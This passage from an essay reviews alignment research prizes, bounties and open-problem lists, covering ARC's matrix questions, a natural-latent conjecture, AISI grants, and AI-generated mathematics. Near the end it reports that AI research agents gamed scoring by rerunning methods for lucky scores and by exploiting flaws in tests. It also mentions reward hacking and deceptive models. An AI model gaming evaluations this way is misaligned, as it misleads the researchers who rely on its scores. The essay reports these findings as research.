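All these puzzles are proxies for the real alignment problem, because a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not have a single trigger or a rule that fits in a sentence. Even a method that solves the puzzles may not work on such a model, though one that fails them is unlikely to.

### Two questions about matrices

Mathematical bounties have a different strength, because the question can come straight from an alignment researcher's work. After its contest on ELK, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 in 2023 for an answer to either of two questions about matrices, which are tables of numbers. The first question, from the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, is:

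*Given* m *entries of an* n × n *matrix, including the diagonal, is there an algorithm that decides in time* Õ(*nm*) *whether the matrix has a real, symmetric, positive semidefinite completion?*

A completion fills in the missing entries. A symmetric matrix *B* is positive semidefinite if *v*ᵀ*Bv* ≥ 0 for every vector *v*. The notation Õ(*nm*) means that the number of steps grows in proportion to *nm*, ignoring logarithmic factors. For example, this matrix has 12 known entries out of 16:

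| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | ? | −1 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| **3** | ? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **4** | −1 | ? | 1 | 1 |

A positive semidefinite matrix with 1s on its diagonal is a table of the cosines of the angles between arrows. A cosine of 1 means that two arrows point the same way, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. Here, arrows 1 and 2 point the same way, as do arrows 2 and 3, and arrows 3 and 4. Arrows 1 and 4 must therefore point the same way, but their entry is −1, so no choice of the missing numbers makes the matrix positive semidefinite.

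This is easy to see with four arrows, but computing it for thousands is slow. If *n* is 10,000 and *m* is 100,000, then *nm* is a billion. Standard calculations on the full matrix take about *n*³ steps, or a trillion.

The second question was how to construct a matrix of this kind equally fast, given some of the entries of *AA*ᵀ for a known matrix *A*. Both questions came from ARC's work on estimating how a neural network behaves without a full proof. Since *v*ᵀ*AA*ᵀ*v* is the squared length of *A*ᵀ*v*, it can't be negative, and ARC wanted its estimates to be nonnegative for every *v* at once.

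Contestants didn't need to know this to attempt the problem. ARC would accept either an algorithm or a proof that the task was as hard as a problem already believed to be difficult. It expected a correct answer to be about as easy to verify as a good paper in theoretical computer science. If it received more than five wrong answers, it might apply a stricter standard to save time.

No one fully solved either problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results* lists three $500 awards for partial progress. One went to Elad Hazan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his work on optimisation, who had solved a related problem. Another went to Shalev Ben-David, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, who connected the question to a quantity that mathematicians already study. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos shared the third for an analysis they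 posted as a comment. Like the outsiders who did well on InnoCentive, Hazan and Ben-David were experts who could apply what they knew to a short problem from another field.

The contest, which cost $1,500 in prizes, still helped ARC decide to change a goal it might otherwise have pursued for much longer. ARC's researchers concluded that they probably weren't overlooking a simple solution, and stopped requiring their estimates to be non-negative in every direction at once. They now required only that an estimate be non-negative for a particular *v* once someone supplied a proof for that *v*. A few months without a solution is weak evidence that a problem is hard, but Eric Neyman of ARC had also proved that a related requirement was impossible under a standard assumption about computation.

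In an update to the forum version of *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, ARC also warned that the first question probably had no solution as posed, and advised against starting work on it. The difficulty was that ARC wanted the running time to grow only with the logarithm of the precision, so that reducing the permitted error from 1/100 to 1/10,000 would double the running time. If the time grew in proportion to the precision, the same change would make the algorithm 100 times slower.

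A few months after the contest, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) solved weaker versions that allow this faster growth. ARC had guessed that this would be possible but challenging. The published question continued to attract useful work after the prize had ended.

Of all these contests, this one's question was the most closely connected to the organisers' own research. But it was a small part of one approach to alignment, and ARC could drop the requirement behind it without giving up the approach. ARC's researchers did the hard part themselves, which was deciding which properties an estimate should have.

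### A score and a judge together

In 2026, ARC launched a contest that combines scores with expert judgement. Entrants estimate the average output of a random neural network by analysing its weights. The obvious alternative is sampling, or running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. Sampling is simple, but halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. It is even worse at finding rare events. If a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have only about a 0.1% chance of including such an input.

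Software scores the entries, and the highest scorers win prizes. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) describe two further prizes, of $10,000 and $20,000, for the methods that most improve ARC's understanding of the problem. An entrant can raise a score by adjusting constants or optimising code, which teaches ARC very little. The judges will probably start with the written explanations of the highest-scoring entries and look for new ideas that made a large difference. This means they don't have to read every explanation, and an unknown entrant can get theirs read by scoring well.

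ARC encourages entrants to use AI, but requires them to say how much of the code and explanation came from a model, and to label as guesswork any explanation they haven't verified. Without that rule, the judges could receive a program that clearly works with a persuasive but false explanation of why it works.

The contest also uses random networks as a proxy for trained ones. Random networks haven't learned anything, so they can't be deceptive or have goals. ARC hopes to explain trained networks eventually, and a method that works only on random ones won't be enough.

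### A bounty that the organisers tried to claim

In *$500 Bounty Problem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) offered a bounty for a proof about two kinds of natural latents. This is their term for summaries that, in Wentworth's theory, any mind would find useful.

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 500 times, then another 500 times. Call the two sets of results *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the bias Λ. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second set from the first. Either set alone also reveals most of what both together would reveal about the bias. Λ is a *stochastic* natural latent with error ε if

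*I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) ≤ ε,  *I*(Λ; *X*₂ | *X*₁) ≤ ε,  *I*(Λ; *X*₁ | *X*₂) ≤ ε

where *I*(*A*; *B* | *C*) is how much *A* reveals about *B* to someone who already knows *C*. It is a *deterministic* natural latent with error ε if

*I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) ≤ ε,  *H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≤ ε,  *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≤ ε

where *H*(Λ | *X*₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing *X*₁.

The exact bias fails the second definition, because 500 tosses can't determine its tenth decimal place. Rounding the bias makes it easier to determine, but rounding too much leaves out information that the two sets of tosses share. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a good compromise always exists. They expected that if there is a stochastic natural latent with error ε, there is also a deterministic one with an error of perhaps 2ε or 3ε. Deterministic latents are simpler to work with, and a proof would show that using them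 loses no generality.

Several people posted partial ideas. One tried to build the new summary directly from the observations, and an organiser replied that this probably wouldn't work. The organiser later admitted being wrong. By then the entrant was stuck, and concluded that they probably lacked the right skills. The bounty's terms were clear, but a specialist's informal advice may have discouraged a reasonable approach.

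In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty with their own proof and jokingly awarded themselves the $500. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen write that they had planned to attempt the bounty, but decided to study the new proof as practice and perhaps improve it. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw. A note on the original post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, confirms that Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair the flawed step.

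Wentworth and Lorell accepted a false proof even though they had set the question and knew the subject better than anyone. Harwood and Gillen caught the mistake because they were checking every step as a way to learn. A mathematical claim can be checked in principle, but someone has to do the checking, and the bounty set aside no money for that.

Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026 after working with AI models for about a month. *Redux* (Lorell, 2026) presents the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. This check doesn't rule out a mistake in translating the conjecture into Lean, but a reader who had translated it independently confirmed that the proof also established their version.

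Under the theorem, the sum of the three deterministic errors is at most 1,771 times the sum of the stochastic errors. If the stochastic errors total 0.001 bits, the deterministic errors total at most 1.771 bits. That limit is more than the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, so the guarantee would often be useless. Readers soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, which lowers the limit in this example to 0.096 bits. Another reader, also using AI, extended the theorem to more than two sets of observations. The true constant is at least 1.948, and Lorell's tests suggest that it is around 2.

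The proof hasn't yet changed the research much. Wentworth and Lorell had expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents", but one of the readers who worked on the bound doubted it was especially important to the wider theory. Lorell hadn't studied closely how the proof works and hoped a simpler one would provide more insight. Even a perfect proof wouldn't show whether the concepts inside AI models are natural latents, which is what matters for alignment.

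A second bounty may have asked for a proof of a false claim. Wentworth and Lorell's *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* concerns information that either of two variables reveals as fully as both do together. It asks for a proof that one nearly deterministic summary can always contain all such information. A reader who had run into essentially the same problem noticed that it generalised a known idea in information theory, Gács–Körner common information, and sketched a possible counterexample. In the counterexample, each piece of shared information comes with a little irremovable noise. One piece has little enough noise to qualify, but a summary of a thousand pieces would contain the noise from all of them. The reader hadn't worked out every detail, but suggested a better question, which would allow more noise in summaries that contain more shared information.

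## Published lists of open problems and who has taken them up

An open problem list has no closing date and usually no reward, whereas Wentworth and Lorell could close their bounty when they thought they had an answer. A list's authors can leave later readers to decide whether anyone has solved a problem.

A published list of open problems is easy to run but hard to evaluate. Nobody has to report a failed attempt, and someone who solves a listed problem may never have read the list. Citations are easy to count, but they mostly measure attention. An author can cite a list in the first paragraph to show that a topic matters without working on any of the listed problems.

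### What became of four lists

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain five problems to machine learning researchers. Other researchers have cited the paper thousands of times, but nobody has fully solved any of the five problems.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Early work | What became of it |
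|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase to clean faster | Victoria Krakovna and others at DeepMind penalised agents for changes they couldn't undo | Researchers tested such penalties mostly in small simulated worlds |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess | DeepMind researchers built tiny test worlds where agents could cheat | Still a common problem in training language models |
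| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because nobody has time to check every object | Christiano, Amodei and others trained agents on people's preferences | Companies use the method widely, but it fails when evaluators can't spot mistakes |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | OpenAI released simulated robots with hazards to avoid | Mostly a topic in robotics |
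| Changed surroundings | Use office cleaning methods in a factory, where they are dangerous | Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed that a model's low confidence gives some warning of unfamiliar inputs | Detection has improved but isn't reliable |

The work on preferences had the most influence. In 2017, the researchers trained a simulated figure to do a backflip without writing a definition of one. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better clip in each pair, and a second model learned to predict their choices. If that model gives two clips total rewards of *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

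eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

A clip that scores one point higher should therefore be preferred about 73% of the time. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the backflip, and AI companies later used the same approach, now called RLHF, to train chatbots. But Christiano and Amodei had also written the list, so this success doesn't show that the list brought in anyone new. The others in the table were mostly machine learning researchers, who could work on the problems without leaving their own field.

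MIRI's technical agenda, written by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein in 2014, drew on logic and decision theory instead. One of its questions was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to work out, such as whether a very distant digit of π is even. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues answered it with "logical induction", which treats probabilities as prices at which traders can bet. The prices are acceptable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices, but the program is far too slow to use. One of the five, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, later told newcomers under the username tsvibt that there is no list of the important problems.

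Other parts of the agenda remain open. Thornley and Hudson were still working on one of its topics, corrigibility, a decade later. In 2024, MIRI prioritized policy and public communication, and the team working on the agenda left.

Neel Nanda wrote *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) largely for newcomers to the study of the algorithms inside AI models. He graded the problems by difficulty and invited people to record which ones they were working on. Several concerned superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. In 2023, Wes Gurnee, an MIT doctoral student in operations research, used a technique from his field to find small groups of neurons that represent particular features. Gurnee was the kind of outsider that supporters of open lists hope to attract, but Nanda co-authored the work, and his guidance may have mattered more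 than the list.

Later that year, two groups published promising results on superposition using sparse autoencoders, the tool that Matthew Clarke studied at PIBBSS. Related work had begun before Nanda's list appeared. In 2025, the team Nanda leads at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because a simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests. Nobody seems to have published a full list of which of the 200 problems have been solved.

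*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and 27 others, reviews the whole subject. Sharkey and several colleagues have taken up one of its main problems, how to divide a network into meaningful parts. They split the network's weights into pieces so that it needs only a few pieces for any one input. They first tried this on toy models, and it is too early to say how useful the method will be.

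Apart from the machine learning researchers who took up *Concrete Problems*, most of the solvers whose work is easy to trace wrote the list they used or worked closely with someone who did. Outsiders who solved a listed problem alone would be harder to trace, so this pattern may partly reflect whose work is visible. Still, it suggests that a list is more useful to outsiders who can talk to its authors.

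### A list with grants attached

The Alignment Project, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), combined grants with a list of questions for particular disciplines. For learning theorists, AISI describes alignment failures as cases where a system that learned well in one setting fails in another, for instance because its inputs have changed or its reward was wrong. Theorists can recognise this as a familiar kind of problem.

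The UK AI Security Institute welcomed applicants who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. It offered successful applicants computing credits and an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with throughout the project, so newcomers wouldn't have to work from the list alone.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how AISI chose which projects to fund. Staff assessed applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. They shortlisted 101 applications and helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final choice. Nearly six in ten shortlisted applications got a grant. The winning projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition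 to safeguard AI development*.

The projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. AISI describes three:

- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information. One of their questions is how to use an AI system's ability to forget on purpose, which people don't have.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method based on physics. Ordinary methods can produce good models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The new method should reach solutions with known probabilities, which might make training easier to steer.
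- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

The economists and physicists come from other fields, but they are experienced researchers. Silverstein is a string theorist, so she is close to the kind of recruit Yudkowsky wished alignment had attracted. People without a strong research record would probably have done worse, because the reviewers judged the team as well as the idea.

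The grants that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) awarded in February 2026 averaged around £450,000, more than ARC paid in prizes for the whole ELK contest. Grants of this size can let researchers spend years on a problem. The announcement describes what the teams plan to do, so there is little basis yet for judging the results. AISI originally promised a second round for summer 2026 but now considers a similar programme unlikely this year, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

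### Four thousand problems for one model

OpenAI has shown that broadcast search can also work in reverse, by giving one solver thousands of problems. On 6 October 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it published solutions or progress on roughly one in 11.

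A person might spend years on one of these problems and fail, but each attempt by the model took far less effort. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot. OpenAI therefore didn't need to know in advance which problems the model could solve.

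Mathematicians had been compiling suitable lists of open problems for decades. Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, many of them short and exact. In an early count reported in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, Terence Tao found eight Erdős problems on which AI had made meaningful progress by itself and six more on which it had found and extended earlier research. Tao thought AI was well suited to the many obscure problems that few people had tried, some of which were fairly easy.

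AI soon solved harder problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Supporters of open contests hope that outsiders will make this kind of connection. An AI model that has learned from papers in every field can make such connections without anyone advertising the problem to the right specialist.

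### What a checked proof establishes

A model can attempt an exactly stated problem without asking what its author meant, and readers can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Even so, checking is less automatic than it sounds. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, explains that someone first has to confirm that the code states the right theorem. It gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

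*For all natural numbers* a, b, c *and* n, *if* n ≥ 3, *then* aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake, accidentally making a statement too easy, is more dangerous because the statement can then have a valid proof.

About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, Xena found about 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because one had a sign error and the other two depended on it. None of the three had Lean code.

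Formal proofs can also be very long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* notes that the proof about unit distances was 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised. When Anthropic asked the blogger who wrote the Xena post to look at 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

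An organiser can prevent the most basic mismatch by publishing the official statement in Lean before anyone starts. This works for a question like ARC's about matrices. For eliciting latent knowledge, the organiser would first have to define what a model knows, which is a large part of the problem.

### Whether AI has solved a listed alignment problem

Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture about natural latents is probably the clearest example of a posted question that AI has helped settle. Lorell proved it with AI models in August 2026. AI has also done well on problems with a numerical score.

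One of these is weak-to-strong supervision, which asks how to train a capable model when the only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, and OpenAI listed it as a topic for grants in 2023. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave it to nine AI agents that could run experiments and share their findings. They scored each method by

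(*P* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)

where *W* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and *P* is its accuracy after training with the new method. If *W* is 60% and *S* is 80%, for example, a score of 0.97 means an accuracy of 79.4%.

Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chatbot answers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, because they worked for 800 hours in total and could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another of their top methods gave no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on a full-size Anthropic model. The agents nearly solved the laboratory version of the problem, but nobody knows whether their methods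 would work for people supervising a superhuman system.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner later compared AI agents with alignment specialists in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, including reward hacking from the 2016 list. Teams of five agents looked for ways to train small models out of each one. The researchers also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours proposing a method. The specialists covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

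This comparison was uneven too, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The specialists couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Models trained with the agents' methods also scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases, though each drop was within the margin of error.

Chen and colleagues started 30 new agent runs from a specialist's idea and 30 without one, and the two sets did about equally well. If experienced alignment researchers can't improve the agents' search on problems like these, most outsiders probably can't either. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4, compared with $150 for a specialist's.

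But AI agents don't necessarily make many independent attempts. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic training approach. Wen and colleagues also saw their agents converge on a few ideas, as the ELK entrants had, and got better results by giving each agent a different starting direction. Chen and colleagues saw no improvement when they tried something similar with directions written by specialists, so the benefit may depend on the problem.

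The agents also exploited the rules, as human entrants do. Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. Wen and colleagues found that their agents could do well on a mathematics test without using the weak teacher, because the most common answer to a problem was often correct.

Both studies depended on scores the researchers trusted, and Chen and colleagues contrast their tasks with eliciting latent knowledge. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay in the newsletter of Jan Leike, one of Wen's co-authors, argues that when AI systems do things people no longer understand, alignment research becomes like improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". The essay calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved. It reports little progress on difficult tasks without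 clear answers, even though the team's oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. But it also argues that people may be able to automate a good deal of alignment research before solving the hard problem.

### Entries that take minutes to write

AI makes it much easier to produce an entry for a judged contest. *Automated alignment research abductively* describes giving two papers to a research assistant called Liz Lemma, apparently an AI system, and getting back four complete papers on related topics about 30 minutes later. The author thought the new papers were imperfect but well reasoned.

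Erich Grunewald's guesses about Open Philanthropy's contest imply that writing an entry took about 19 times as long as judging it. At Liz Lemma's speed, a paper takes seven and a half minutes to write, so a judge who spends 1.4 hours on it works 11 times as long as it took to write. People used to have a reason not to submit weak ideas, because writing one up took days. If it no longer does, judges could have far more to read without getting any more good ideas.

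Careful human judging still takes a lot of expert work, even in mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested several AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research and published referee reports on the answers. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that 30 mathematicians gathered at Harvard to grade the answers. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of the four AI systems. An alignment contest with several hundred entries couldn't provide three experts for every question, and its experts would agree less about what counts as correct.

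Organisers can reduce the burden on judges by starting with the highest-scoring entries, as ARC plans to, or by marking down obvious AI writing, as Harms does. Retroactive prizes like Harms's avoid the problem of entries, but someone still has to find the good work among everything published.

Requiring a Lean proof makes entrants do most of the checking. That would be unfair to someone with a good idea but no experience of formal proof, unless AI can translate the idea into Lean. The requirement also excludes conceptual work, so it reduces the judges' workload only in contests that relied least on their opinions.

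### What is left for human outsiders

Outsiders might contribute by getting an AI to solve a listed problem. Epoch AI, a research group, posts unsolved mathematics problems that mathematicians have contributed. Its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* congratulates Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who were the first to get a solution to one of these problems from GPT-5.4 Pro, and offers them co-authorship of any resulting paper. But Epoch AI then got solutions from three leading models using its own automated set-up. A list's organisers can run the models themselves, so an outsider who contributes only a prompt may soon not be needed.

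People who enjoyed working on such problems also lose something. Willison (2026) quotes Jake Boggan, who had spent thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a question about networks, while working in various other fields. The conjecture was one of the problems in OpenAI's October release, and Boggan wrote that the news "somehow makes me sad in a far-off way". Open lists appeal to people partly because anyone might solve a problem on them. Fewer outsiders may start if they expect an AI to solve the problems first, and some of those who never start might have become good researchers.

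There is more work in judging, at least for now. When the Xena post was written, its author knew of no one who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions behind an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Those definitions are in about 5,600 lines of code, and checking them takes knowledge of the mathematics and of Lean, but not the ability to find the proof. In alignment, Harwood and Gillen found the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's first proof while working through it to learn the subject. An organiser could pay newcomers to look for such flaws. As AI gets better at finding mistakes, the work most likely to remain for people is deciding whether a statement matches what its authors meant.

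Posing problems may be a better use of outsiders' knowledge. Anthropic (2026) highlights the First Proof organisers' point that most modern research consists of working out what the question is. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which AI agents can improve their scores without exploiting flaws. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for methods, and people refine the results.

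Outsiders have some record of finding failures that AI companies hadn't measured, as the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize did. A nurse, an accountant or a translator will know ways an AI system can be subtly wrong that an alignment researcher would miss. Someone would still have to turn each example into a test with reliable answers, which takes research skill, though AI can help with that.

This is less promising for the problems that tsvibt and Wentworth consider hardest, because even specialists can't yet say what a good question would be. Outsiders may contribute most to those problems by testing the assumptions behind an answer. If an AI proved a theorem about incentives for Bergemann and Morris's project, Lean could verify every step, but it would take someone who knows how institutions behave to notice that the theorem assumes overseers who never get tired or take bribes.
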